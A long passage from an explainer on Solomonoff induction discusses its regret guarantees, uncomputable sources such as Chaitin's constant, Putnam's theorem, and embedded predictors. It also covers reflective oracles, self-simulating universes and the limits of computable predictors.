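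The post's main evidence is that computers can simulate all the known laws of physics to any chosen precision, except near singularities, where quantum gravity matters. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because simulating a law to any chosen precision doesn't provide an exact copy. In the doubling universe, a computer that has the first 50 digits of the starting number gets 50 steps right but has no information about the 51st.

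Schervish was challenging this assumption when he quipped that nature needn't share the statisticians' limits. Logic doesn't rule out a *halting oracle*, a device that correctly reports whether any given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can do this. The post describes real randomness as plausible and a halting oracle as extremely unlikely, and objects that Solomonoff induction can't reliably tell the two apart. As commenters replied, randomness isn't a problem, because programs can read random bits.

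Even a halting oracle would be easy for the Solomonoff predictor to forecast. Suppose the oracle goes through a numbered list of programs and reports whether each one halts. No program can print all the reports. But if you knew that exactly 412,907 of the first million programs halt, you could run them all in parallel, wait until 412,907 had stopped, and conclude that the rest never will. The predictor's mixture contains a program that does this. The two numbers take about 40 bits, so if the instructions take another 1,000, the predictor loses at most about 1,040 bits over a million reports. Giving each outcome a 50% chance would lose a million bits. Doubling the length of the list adds about two bits to the predictor's limit, although its total loss never stops growing.

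### Competing with every program

Schervish's quip also suggests a second defense of the predictor: statisticians are limited to what is computable, even if nature is not. Sterkenburg considers dropping the claim that nature is computable and asking only that the predictor do about as well as every forecasting method people could develop, assuming all such methods are computable.

Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, objected that there is no reason to assume a computable universe. Yudkowsky replied that Solomonoff's distribution doesn't assume one, but is "trying to beat any computable probability distribution you could put over the universe". Even if no program can simulate the physics, the mixture contains a program that reasons about it as you do, provided your reasoning is computable. By the regret inequality, the predictor's total log loss exceeds that program's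 by at most the program's length in bits, whatever the universe is like. The online post *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* also says that a computable human can't beat the predictor's total log score by more than a constant.

A later writer on the forum LessWrong compared our way of making predictions to a map and the world to the territory, and said that only the map has to be computable. On this view, the programs in the mixture are methods of prediction, and simulating a universe is just one such method. Demski and Garrabrant similarly say that Hutter's agent AIXI assumes that all algorithms are computable, not that the world is.

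Sterkenburg compares the argument to one by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove induction will work but argued that it will work if any method does. The Solomonoff predictor's guarantee is a little weaker, because its regret is limited but its forecasts aren't guaranteed to converge on every sequence where another method's do.

### Two devices with the same digits

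The LessWrong example uses *Chaitin's constant*, the probability that a universal machine eventually halts if coin tosses supply its program. This number is definite for any given machine, but no program can print all its digits. The first n binary digits would be enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt. Over the whole sequence, no program can beat a 50% forecast for each digit by more than a fixed number of bits.

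Suppose two devices take turns showing these digits, with the second always repeating the digit the first has just shown. A 30-bit program can give each of the first device's digits a 50% chance and then give a 100% chance to the second device repeating it. Over 1,000 pairs of digits this program loses 1,000 bits, so the predictor loses at most 1,030. A predictor that treated the devices as independent fair coins would lose 2,000. The ideal predictor can use one uncomputable device to forecast another, although no program in its mixture can compute the digits of either.

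That limit covers only the total loss and doesn't determine which digits the loss falls on. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the predictor must eventually become confident about the repeated digits, even if somebody chooses the others arbitrarily, provided its forecasts are rescaled to add up to one. In their proof, stopping a program at the first repeat it gets wrong turns it into a description of a finite string. Such a description has to specify where the string ends, so the combined weight of all the wrong programs is negligible compared with that of programs that print the data and carry on.

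Without the rescaling, the predictor can fail because, on some sequences, programs that stop printing keep taking a share of the probability at the repeated digits. This loss does little harm when an exact copy is possible.

The predictor's confidence can also grow slowly. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) proved that the probabilities it gives to wrong repeats can add up to infinity, whereas with an exact copy the sum of these errors is finite. Even without an exact copy, the sum of the squared errors is finite, so the errors shrink to zero.

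Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of two people who wonder whether the sun will ever fail to rise. One of them also receives the daily output of a black box. For some outputs, that person worries less and less about tomorrow but remains convinced that the sun will someday fail to rise, while the other comes to believe that it never will. The problem seems minor in practice, because the box's output would have to be uncomputable, and any computable source has zero probability of producing such an output.

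### Doing as well as the best program

The predictor is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best program, so if every program forecasts badly, it may too. If the universe contains even a single device that displays the binary digits of Chaitin's constant, the predictor will have a log loss of about one bit per digit forever. Its regret will still be almost zero, because no program does much better. Someone with a halting oracle could calculate the digits and predict them perfectly.

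Dai asked what would happen if people could use uncomputable physics in their own thinking. Their methods might then no longer be in the mixture. If they consulted a device whose output the predictor could also see, some program could use that output too, as with the paired devices. But if the device were hidden from the predictor, it could give them an unlimited advantage. The second defense therefore still depends on some assumptions about physics. Brains are physical, so if nature isn't computable, human reasoning may not be either.

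The result also depends on how we score the forecasts. Dai imagined a being that can calculate the predictor's forecast before each bit and always emits the bit with the lower predicted probability. A forecaster who always guesses the bit with the higher predicted probability is then wrong every time. A trivial program that always guesses 0 is right whenever the predictor gives 1 the higher probability, which happens infinitely often, so its lead in correct guesses grows without limit.

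Yudkowsky replied that log loss is the better measure, and that by this measure the predictor's extra loss compared with a fair-coin program is finite. Its forecasts would have to move towards 50%. Suppose the fair-coin program is 20 bits long. It loses exactly one bit per step, and the predictor can lose at most 20 bits more than that in total. The predictor could therefore give the true bit a probability of 40% or less at most 62 times.

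This defends the forecasts well, but it defends decisions based on them less well. Dai then described a betting game with no adversary, built from numbers that grow faster than any sequence a program can calculate. The predictor makes tiny losing bets infinitely often, while a person could prove that never making them is better. Demski and Garrabrant note that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions, unlike those for its predictions, all require realizability.

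### Beliefs with nothing true to settle on

Limited regret is compatible with some very bad beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant list what can go wrong if realizability fails:

- the weights of the hypotheses can oscillate forever;
- the probabilities may not be calibrated;
- estimates of averages and other statistics can be arbitrarily bad;
- estimates of hidden quantities can be bad;
- the reasoner may fail to identify what causes what.

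A forecaster with only two hypotheses shows how the first two can happen. One hypothesis is that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the other is that it lands heads 30% of the time, and they start with equal weight. The coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 70% hypothesis by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. The 70% hypothesis has 99.4% of the weight when heads are ahead by six, and 0.6% when tails are ahead by six. With probability one, a fair coin reaches both leads infinitely often, so the forecaster keeps switching from near-certainty in one false hypothesis to near-certainty in the other.

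Forecasts are *calibrated* if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. This forecaster spends most of its time giving heads a probability close to 70% or close to 30%, and in both cases heads come up half the time. Yet its total loss is never more than one bit above that of either of its two hypotheses. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) cites a 1982 result by the statistician A. P. Dawid that a Bayesian assigns probability 1 to its own forecasts being calibrated. This forecaster does so too, because it is certain that one of its two hypotheses about the coin is true.

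The Solomonoff predictor would handle this coin easily, since its mixture includes a fair coin. Only an uncomputable source could cause it similar trouble. Dai's adversary produces a 0 whenever the predictor puts the chance of a 1 slightly above 50%, and a 1 whenever the predictor puts it slightly below. These forecasts are badly calibrated when taken one at a time, but errors on either side of 50% can cancel out when we group the forecasts.

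Kusum proves that a variant of the predictor is calibrated in roughly this grouped sense on every sequence, computable or not. The variant has access to a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what randomized programs will do, including programs that use the oracle.

Kusum's variant can also learn a rule that covers only part of the world. Suppose that whenever the barometer drops, the chance of rain is between 60% and 80%, and that nothing else about the weather is computable. The variant's forecasts after a drop approach that range with probability one. If the rule takes 100 bits to state, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than ten percentage points is at most about 3,500, apart from a constant.

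## Why the predictor cannot be part of the universe it copies

So far the predictor has been outside the universe it predicts. An *embedded predictor* is a physical part of that universe and obeys its laws. If the universe is computable, some program can do whatever an embedded predictor does. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved a theorem that implies no program can do what the Solomonoff predictor does.

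### A sequence that defeats any computable predictor

Putnam was criticizing the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, whose courses Solomonoff had attended. Sterkenburg describes the argument as a clash between two reasonable demands on a universal prediction method. The method should eventually pick up every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable, since otherwise it hardly counts as a method. Putnam showed that no method can do both. His original proof was fairly involved, but Sterkenburg gives a proof of only a few lines.

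Any predictor that is a program can be used to build a computable sequence that it predicts badly. Before each bit, we run the predictor to find the probability it gives to a 1. If that probability is at least one half, the next bit is a 0. Otherwise, it is a 1. The predictor therefore never gives the true bit a probability above one half, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step. The sequence is computable because the predictor is a program and the rule for choosing each bit adds only a few instructions.

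Laplace's rule, which predicted the color of ravens, is a simple test case. If k of the first n bits were 1s, the rule sets the probability that the next bit is 1 to (k + 1)/(n + 2).

| Step | Data so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
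| 6 | 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 1.22 |

Laplace's rule fails to predict the sequence 010101…, which a child could continue, because it counts the 1s without taking their order into account.

A programmer could add a few lines that check for alternation. But the improved predictor is also a program, so the same recipe produces another sequence that defeats it, and this remains true after every further repair.

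The Solomonoff predictor does much better on these sequences. Suppose a computable predictor is a program of 10,000 bits, and the instructions for choosing the contrary bits take another 100. The resulting sequence has a complexity of at most 10,100 bits, so the Solomonoff predictor loses at most 10,100 bits on it in total, while the computable predictor loses at least a million bits on the first million steps.

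Dai used an imaginary adversary to define a sequence that defeats the Solomonoff predictor in the same way. But no program can print that sequence, because no program can calculate the forecasts it depends on. The Solomonoff predictor is meant to learn only sequences that a program can print, so its failure on this one is expected.

Mixing all the computable predictors doesn't get around Putnam's theorem because, as Solomonoff noted in 1964, the mixture isn't computable. No program can list exactly the computable predictors, and a similar argument about functions of whole numbers shows why. Suppose a program could list every function that some program calculates without ever getting stuck, as f1, f2, f3 and so on. Let g(n) be one more than the nth function's value at n. A program could calculate g without getting stuck, so g must be on the list, say in 50th place. But then g(50) would be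 one more than itself, which is impossible. So any list that a program can produce either leaves out some of these functions or includes programs that get stuck. The universal machine's programs include ones that get stuck, which is why the Solomonoff predictor's probabilities can add up to less than one.

### A lamp that does the opposite

Suppose a computable universe contained a machine that gave the Solomonoff predictor's forecasts for any data fed into it. Someone could then connect it to a lamp. Each minute, the machine would forecast whether the lamp will flash, and the wiring would make the lamp do whichever the machine had assigned the lower probability, so the machine would never give the true outcome a probability above one half.

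But in a computable universe, the lamp's record is computable, since a program can simulate the universe and use a pointer to the lamp to print its flashes. The Solomonoff predictor converges on every computable sequence, so the machine would have to become almost certain of the right outcome. This is a contradiction, so no computable universe contains such a machine.

If uncomputable physics allowed someone to build the machine and the lamp, the lamp's record would be uncomputable, and no program could be an exact copy of that universe. So only a predictor outside the universe can have an exact copy of it in its mixture. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about Hutter's agent AIXI, which must be made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than the environments it deals with.

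### A predictor with a time limit

A weaker predictor could consider only programs that are shorter than some fixed length and take at most t steps to output each bit. The resulting mixture is computable, and Hutter's AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI, has similar limits.

Soares points out that this predictor gives zero probability to its own existence. It considers only programs that run for at most t steps between bits. To make a forecast, it has to run all of them, which takes more than t steps. The universe containing it has to carry out those steps too, so that universe also runs for more than t steps between bits and is not among the programs the predictor considers.

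For example, about a million programs are shorter than 20 bits. If each program may run for up to a million steps, a forecast can take 10^12 steps, a million times the limit for one program. If that limit is raised to 10^12 steps, a forecast can take 10^18.

The limited predictor may still forecast its own data well. If its camera points at a traffic light, a tiny program can print the colors without simulating the street or the predictor. The regret inequality also still holds for every program the predictor considers. But the predictor loses realizability, at least for a program that simulates its world step by step, because that program starts with zero weight and no evidence can raise it.

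Soares concludes that an embedded predictor has to reason about universes it can't compute, which means reasoning under logical uncertainty. Even the goal is hard to state, because the score by which the Solomonoff predictor is ideal averages over all computable environments, and nearly all of those don't contain the predictor. Averaging over only the environments that do contain it would require a satisfactory definition of what it means for a program to contain a predictor, which nobody has. It is also unclear how to score a predictor that can build itself new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict.

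### When a forecast changes the outcome

Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone trying to map the final route of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route. A finished road can be mapped accurately, but any map of this one will be wrong. In the contrary lamp, a wire plays the same role as the builders.

Whether a correct forecast exists depends on how the event responds to it. Let r(q) be the actual probability of the event if the forecaster announces a probability of q. The announcement is consistent if r(q) = q. These four cases have invented numbers:

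| Event | Actual probability after a forecast of q | Consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 30%, whatever the forecast | 30% |
| A traffic jam that some drivers avoid if warned | 90% − 0.6q | 56.25% |
| A run on a bank | 100% if q is above 50%, otherwise 0% | 0% and 100% |
| A road bending left, with contrary builders | 0% if q is 50% or more, otherwise 100% | None |

If the response changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast is consistent. The actual probability can't be below the forecast at q = 0 or above it at q = 1, so the two must be equal at some q from 0 to 1. No forecast is consistent for the contrary builders because their response jumps from 100% to 0% at a forecast of 50%.

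When two forecasts are consistent, as with the bank, the forecaster can choose which one comes true. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a powerful predictor could control people this way. But if you resolve beforehand to do the opposite of whatever anyone tells you that you will do, a predictor can be right about you only if it keeps its prediction to itself.

In *Newcomb's problem*, the prediction is hidden. You can take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box that holds $1,000. A very accurate predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and left it empty otherwise. Philosophers disagree about what you should do, but the prediction involves no paradox. You can't see it before you choose, so your choice doesn't respond to it, and the consistent forecast is whatever you are going to do.

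If the closed box were made of glass, a consistent prediction might no longer exist. Suppose you decide to take both boxes if you see the million, and only the glass box if you see it is empty. Either prediction would then be false.

Calculating a forecast can affect the world even if the forecast stays hidden. Soares describes a game in which an agent can take one prize from a box of ten, or do a very long calculation that opens the box and releases them all. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot, so the heat from a long calculation can make the box destroy them even though nobody sees the agent's reasoning. An embedded predictor's calculations also use power and give off heat, so a complete forecast of its surroundings has to account for them.

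A predictor outside the universe avoids these problems as long as nobody inside learns its forecasts. It could exactly copy the contrary builders, the map someone gives them and the road they build, and it would forecast the road correctly.

### Whether a part must be smaller than the whole

Many people think an embedded predictor can't contain an exact copy of the universe for the simpler reason that a part can't be as big as the whole. Demski and Garrabrant write, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." A complete model of the universe would have to include the predictor and its model of the universe, which would include the predictor again, and so on forever.

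adamShimi (2020), in *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness*, used a version of this argument in a forum post, and a commenter, Vladimir Nesov, objected that it would also rule out things that exist. A *quine* is a program that prints its own complete code. An English version is:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

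Anyone who follows this instruction prints the whole instruction again, without any endless nesting.

Nesov also argued that descriptions of the same thing can have very different sizes, since some programs are far longer than others that behave identically. Suppose the predictor is a program A, and a shorter program A′ behaves in exactly the same way. A can then contain a complete program for the world, with A′ in A's place. This description of the world is exact, but it is shorter than A, which is only one part of that world. A′ couldn't contain the same description, because the description already contains A′.

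The argument from size is much stronger against running a copy of the universe than against storing one. The objection is right that a program for the whole universe might fit easily on a memory stick, but the predictor has to run that program to forecast anything, which takes far more memory, as well as time.

### A universe that simulates itself

Under some conditions, a computer can even run a simulation of the universe it belongs to. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, a paper revised in March 2026, proves this for universes that consist of a computer and its environment and change in discrete steps. The proof requires that:

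- the universe is deterministic, and some program can calculate its state at any later step from its initial state;
- the environment has a finite number of possible states, while the computer's memory can grow without limit;
- the computer can run any program, with the environment supplying the input.

Wolpert doesn't claim that our universe meets these conditions. He also allows the "universe" to be an isolated part of a larger one, described only coarsely.

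For any future moment, there is then a program that will eventually print the state of the entire universe at that moment, including the state of the computer. A different moment may need a different program, but each one works for every initial state of the environment. The computer's initial state includes the program, so the program needs access to its own code. The logician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem showing that such a program can be written. Quines, which are programs that print their own code, are a simple example.

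The nesting is finite. Suppose the simulation runs at a tenth of the speed of the real universe, and the target is 1,000 seconds after the start. The simulation takes 10,000 seconds to reach the target. In those 1,000 simulated seconds, the simulated computer simulates only 100 seconds. The computer inside that simulation simulates 10 seconds, and the next simulates 1, so the nesting soon ends.

But Wolpert also proves that the simulation always finishes after the moment it simulates, so it can't run ahead of events. In Wolpert's definition, the computer stops when it is done, and its memory then holds only the result. If it finished by the moment it simulates, its memory at that moment would contain a full record of the universe, including both the state of the environment and the memory's own contents. The contents of the memory would then have to be longer than themselves, which is impossible.

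In one of Wolpert's examples, a computer records the state of its environment at noon, cuts itself off, and only counts until one o'clock. It then calculates what the environment did during that hour. Its own state at one o'clock is already known, because it was only counting. If the calculation takes two hours, the complete record of one o'clock is ready at three. In a variation, the computer then starts calculating the state of the universe at three o'clock and might finish at nine, so it keeps producing exact records of the past.

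Wolpert's limit applies to the complete state of the universe. A computer can still forecast some parts of its universe, as astronomers do with eclipses, but not every part. However fast the computer is, it can't correctly announce what the contrary lamp will do before the lamp does it. A self-simulation gets the lamp right only because it finishes after the flash, when the lamp can no longer respond to the result.

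None of this conflicts with Putnam's theorem, which concerns predictors that have to learn any computable sequence from the data alone. Wolpert's computer has nothing to learn because it starts with the laws of its universe and the initial state of its environment.

### An oracle that sometimes tosses a coin

Predictors that forecast each other have the same difficulty as the mapmaker. If two players of rock-paper-scissors each run a complete simulation of the other, each simulation must contain another, and neither player reaches a decision. In game theory, the players avoid this problem by choosing at random. If both choose each move with probability 1/3, each can know the other's probabilities and still have no reason to change its own.

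Reflective oracles extend this solution to programs in general. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs a 1 greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows how an oracle that can answer at random handles a contrary program. The program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to output a 1, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output a 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output a 1, so either answer would be wrong. The oracle therefore answers yes or no with equal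 probability. The program then outputs a 1 exactly half the time, the only case in which the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

The same method works for other probabilities. Suppose the oracle is asked whether a lamp's chance of flashing is above 70%, and the lamp flashes if and only if the oracle answers no. The oracle can answer no 70% of the time, which makes the lamp's chance of flashing exactly 70%. Random answers likewise let the contrary builders' response take the values it would otherwise jump over, so a consistent forecast exists after all.

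The predictor still can't predict whether a contrary lamp will flash. The oracle tosses a new coin for each query, so querying it about the lamp doesn't reveal the answer the lamp received. The predictor's 50% forecast is correct, but it loses one bit per flash. The oracle replaces the contradiction with real chance, which even an exact copy of the universe can't predict.

Leike and colleagues used these oracles to solve a problem about realizability in games. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3/4 of a point if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 1 point and the other gets nothing. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until the first defection, and then defect forever. The best response to that belief is another strategy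 of the same kind, so each player has given positive probability to what the other actually does.

That changes if the players also consider "tit for tat", the strategy of copying the opponent's last move. The best response is then no longer among the strategies they consider. They could add it, but this would change their beliefs and therefore the best response, so they would have to add the new one too. Like the repairs to Laplace's rule, these additions may never end. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop as the core of the problem.

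Leike and colleagues proved that with a reflective oracle, a set of strategies can include every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about that set. A player who uses the best response may still avoid an action forever because it seems risky, and so not learn that it is safe. But players who explore enough, by sometimes acting as if a randomly chosen hypothesis were true, approach an equilibrium in which no player could gain much by changing strategy.

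No program can do everything a reflective oracle does, but Leike and colleagues found a reflective oracle whose answers a program can approximate. The program works through more and more questions, tries tentative answers with increasing precision, and backtracks whenever the answers conflict with what the programs in the questions do. The answers eventually settle, but nobody can tell when they have. A reflective oracle still can't replace a halting oracle, because its random answers give too little information. Demski and Garrabrant object that agents with reflective oracles still need unlimited processing power and therefore know all the consequences of their beliefs, which no real embedded agent does.

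### A predictor among its own hypotheses

Kusum explains why an ordinary oracle doesn't help. Programs with a halting oracle can compute much more, but still none of them can compute the ideal mixture of all such programs. An even stronger oracle has the same problem, so the predictor always needs more computational power than the things it predicts.

With a reflective oracle, the ideal predictor is one of its own hypotheses, and a program that consults the oracle can calculate the predictor's forecasts to any precision. Putnam's recipe doesn't defeat this predictor. The recipe depends on finding which bit the predictor gives the lower probability, and when the forecast is exactly 50%, the oracle may answer at random. The contrary sequence can then become a series of coin tosses, for which 50% is the right forecast.

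This also explains how Kusum's predictor can learn the rule from the earlier example, that the chance of rain is between 60% and 80% after the barometer drops. Because the predictor is among its own hypotheses, so is a corrected version that moves any forecast outside this range to the nearest edge when the barometer has dropped. For example, it changes a forecast of 50% to 60%. This limits the predictor's regret compared with the corrected version, and therefore the number of times its forecasts can be far outside the range. No program can correct the ordinary Solomonoff predictor's forecasts in this way, because no program can calculate them.

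Kusum also constructed an ideal predictor whose forecasts are enough to reconstruct every one of its hypotheses. The probabilities that each hypothesis gives to a 1 after each possible string can be put in a single numbered list. The predictor stores the nth probability on the list, p, in its forecast for the string of n − 1 ones followed by a zero. Its forecast of a 1 is then 1/3 + p/3, so a forecast of 60% means that p is 80%.

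These altered forecasts add at most about 1.6 bits to the total loss, because any actual sequence begins with at most one of the special strings. The hypotheses include every computable universe, so the forecasts contain enough information to reconstruct an exact copy of any deterministic one. But extracting that information can require asking for forecasts on data that the predictor never receives. Kusum's predictors also depend on a reflective oracle, so a program can at best approximate them.

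### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts what it will observe after each action it could take, but it treats its own choice of action as outside the universe. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis these agents consider describes a whole universe with the agent inside it, so the agent's actions are also evidence about the rest of that universe.

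Suppose two identical agents play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. In standard game theory, each player should defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does. But an agent that includes itself in its forecasts expects its twin to make the same choice. It therefore cooperates, because mutual cooperation earns it 3/4 of a point and mutual defection only 1/4.

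A preference for short programs encourages this kind of reasoning. A program that already describes one agent needs few extra bits to describe a similar one, so universes with similar agents get more weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with such a prior always expects some connection between its own behavior and its environment.

They also prove that if the true universe has positive weight in each agent's beliefs, the agents approach what they call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. Each agent then does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its behavior relates to the others' behavior. An agent's beliefs about what would have happened after a different action may be wrong, because it observes only the results of the actions it takes.

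To show that the true universe can have positive weight, Meulemans and colleagues prove that a predictor they call the *Reflective Universal Inductor* exists, and offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles. Its hypotheses include every computable universe, and it can also reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the inductor to make their own forecasts. But because the inductor learns every computable sequence, Putnam's theorem implies that no program can calculate its forecasts, so no computable universe could contain an agent that uses it.

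## Whether the ideal tells us anything about predictors that could exist

No computable universe can contain a Solomonoff predictor, so any predictor built in one will lack some of its guarantees. Solomonoff nevertheless thought the ideal predictor could serve as a "gold standard" for induction systems, and Rathmanner and Hutter agree. An unreachable standard can be useful, as Carnot's ideal heat engine is. No real engine reaches its efficiency, but engineers can calculate how far short theirs falls. The Solomonoff predictor is harder to use in this way because nobody can calculate its forecasts, and a predictor that comes close to it may not share its strengths.

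### Knowing what the work is

A theory can explain something even if nobody would run it as a program. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a programmer complaining to a theorist that an abstract model would take far too long to compute. The theorist replies that nobody intends to run the model, which is meant to explain something that also matters for models people could run.

In *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021), one character says that once we can write code that would solve a problem with unlimited computing power, "we have become less confused". We then know what kind of work we are trying to do and can look for an efficient way to do it, though another character warns that finding one may take a conceptual revolution. The dialogue compares this to chess, which Edgar Allan Poe argued no machine could play well. The mathematician Claude Shannon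 later explained how a computer could play perfectly by examining every possible line of play.

A commenter on the dialogue, gjm, thinks the comparison is too flattering to the Solomonoff predictor, which needs infinite computation. Shannon's full search is enormous but finite, and Shannon also described a shorter search with which a real machine could beat some beginners. By gjm's estimate, a finite version of the Solomonoff predictor would either consider only programs too short to be useful or need more computation than the observable universe could supply.

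According to gjm, someone who starts with no idea how to solve a problem may have to take five steps. The first is to find a solution that needs infinite computing power. The next four reduce the requirement to an absurdly large finite amount, then to a computer the size of the universe, then to a few orders of magnitude more than we have, and finally to something we can run. Each of these may take about as much new understanding as the first step, which is the only one Solomonoff took.

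Other commenters compare the theory to sorting a list by trying every possible order. Twenty names have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, while an ordinary sorting method needs fewer than 100 comparisons. Trying every order doesn't reveal the idea that makes sorting fast, but someone who can write that program understands the task better than someone who can't write any sorting program. Both methods also give the same answer, so a programmer can check one against the other on a short list. Nobody can check a practical predictor against the Solomonoff predictor's forecasts in this way.

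One commenter describes the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences as a working, abridged version of the Solomonoff predictor. You type in the first few terms of a sequence and it lists known sequences that contain them. The encyclopedia is useful, but it relies on rules that mathematicians had already found.

### A starting preference that experience can't supply

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the only known explanation of why general-purpose learning works depends on the theory behind the ideal predictor.

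Their argument starts with a count of possible rules. Suppose an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, and we have seen it turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit these observations, and for each number in the range, exactly one nineteenth of those rules turn 0 into that number. Someone who first treated all rules as equally likely has therefore learned nothing about what the rule does to 0. Results like this are called *No Free Lunch theorems*. To make a useful guess, you have to prefer some rules before you see any data.

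Past experience can't be the original source of that preference. Predicting the next kind of rule from earlier kinds is another prediction problem, so the same count applies. Evolution doesn't help either. Suppose every possible rule is equally common in a population, and creatures die if they give a wrong answer. After three days of tests, all the survivors have the three tested answers right. On the fourth day, one in 19 of them survives a new question, which is no better than chance.

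Ebtekar and colleagues propose preferring whatever is most accessible to the learner. With an internet connection, you can produce the text of *Hamlet* with a short command instead of typing it all out, but no short command will produce next year's sports results. Formally, the universal machine has a second input tape holding everything the learner already knows, including data and programming languages. A program can look things up on that tape, and what it looks up doesn't add to its length.

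Their regret bound then counts only the information about the data that is in a competitor's code but not on the tape. For example, a program that contained the results of next season's 380 Premier League matches would do about 600 bits better than a predictor that gave a win, a draw and a loss equal chances. But nobody could write that program before the season, and Ebtekar and colleagues prove that no short program can create such information from nothing.

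This is a good reply to part of the complaint that simplicity depends on the choice of machine. If you know a language in which the true rule is short, that language is on your tape, and a program needs only its address to use it. Learners with different tapes will still make different forecasts, but Ebtekar and colleagues accept this because they have given up the idea of absolute simplicity.

The bound is less useful for judging real predictors because it ignores computing time, and so leaves out most of the difficulty of building one. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that, with infinite computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. They say the trade-off between computing time and data is beyond the scope of their analysis.

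### What a computable predictor has to contain

Putnam's theorem rules out a computable predictor that learns every computable sequence, but one might still learn all the fairly simple ones. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (dated 2006), Legg (2018) works out how long such a predictor's program would have to be. The predictor has unlimited time, memory and data, only has to name the next bit, and counts as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

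Some very short predictors can learn very complex sequences. A program that always predicts 0 will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros. But a predictor needs a program of about n bits to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits.

Legg describes a predictor that does this by storing one number, the count of programs of up to n bits that print forever. For n = 3, there are 14 programs (ignoring the empty one). Suppose five of them print forever. To predict bit 101, the predictor runs all 14 side by side until five have printed 101 bits. It then finds one of those five whose first 100 bits match the data and uses its next bit as the prediction. Early on, the five may include a program that later stops, but eventually only the programs that print forever get far enough. For n = 1,000, the stored number takes at most about 1,021 bits.

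A predictor much shorter than 1,000 bits can't learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits. Putnam's recipe for a sequence that defeats a predictor adds only a few instructions to the predictor's program, so a 600-bit predictor fails on some sequence with a complexity of not much more than 600 bits. The Solomonoff predictor has a short definition and learns every computable sequence, but no program can compute it.

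A thousand bits would fit in one text message, but finding the right ones is difficult. No general procedure can calculate how many programs print forever, and Legg shows that we can't find the predictor by mathematical proof either once n is large enough. If there were a proof that a particular predictor learned everything up to complexity n, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print that predictor. The search program would need only the axioms and the number n. For large n, it would be shorter than n bits, yet it would print a predictor that can't be described in fewer than about n bits. Legg puts the limit at around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and machine, and concludes that developing very general predictors must become mainly experimental.

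Legg also shows, more encouragingly, that every sequence requiring a long predictor takes an enormous number of steps to compute. If some program can compute the nth bit of a sequence in fewer than 2^n steps for all sufficiently large n, then one fixed, short predictor will learn that sequence, however complex it is. After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the data.

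A computable predictor could therefore learn a deterministic universe like ours, provided some program can simulate it within that generous time limit. But this predictor follows one program at a time, so it could make exponentially more mistakes than the mixture. It is also too slow to use. After 100 bits of data, it would need up to about 6 × 10^60 steps to make its next forecast.

### Two replies that don't fit together

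Critics object that the Solomonoff predictor's forecasts depend on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Defenders reply that any two Solomonoff predictors using different universal machines almost surely agree in the long run. Critics also object that nobody can compute the forecasts, and defenders reply that people can use a computable approximation. The philosopher Sven Neth, whom Sterkenburg cites, argues that defenders can't give both replies because two computable approximations may never agree.

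Long-run agreement requires that neither predictor give zero probability to anything the other gives a positive probability. But every computable predictor gives at most 50% to each bit of the contrary sequence built from its own forecasts, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. Different predictors can give zero probability to different sequences in this way.

Suppose one approximation includes the Thue–Morse rule and a fair coin. Another uses a machine on which the Thue–Morse rule is too long to include, so it has only the coin. If the data follow the Thue–Morse rule, the two predictors disagree more as the data accumulate. The first becomes almost certain of every bit, while the second always gives each bit a probability of 50%. Eventually, the first gives the true next 100 bits a probability of nearly 100%, and the second gives them about 1 in 10^30.

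Defenders could accept only approximations that rule out the same computable sequences in advance. Those would agree in the long run, but the universal prior was meant to avoid ruling out any computable sequence.

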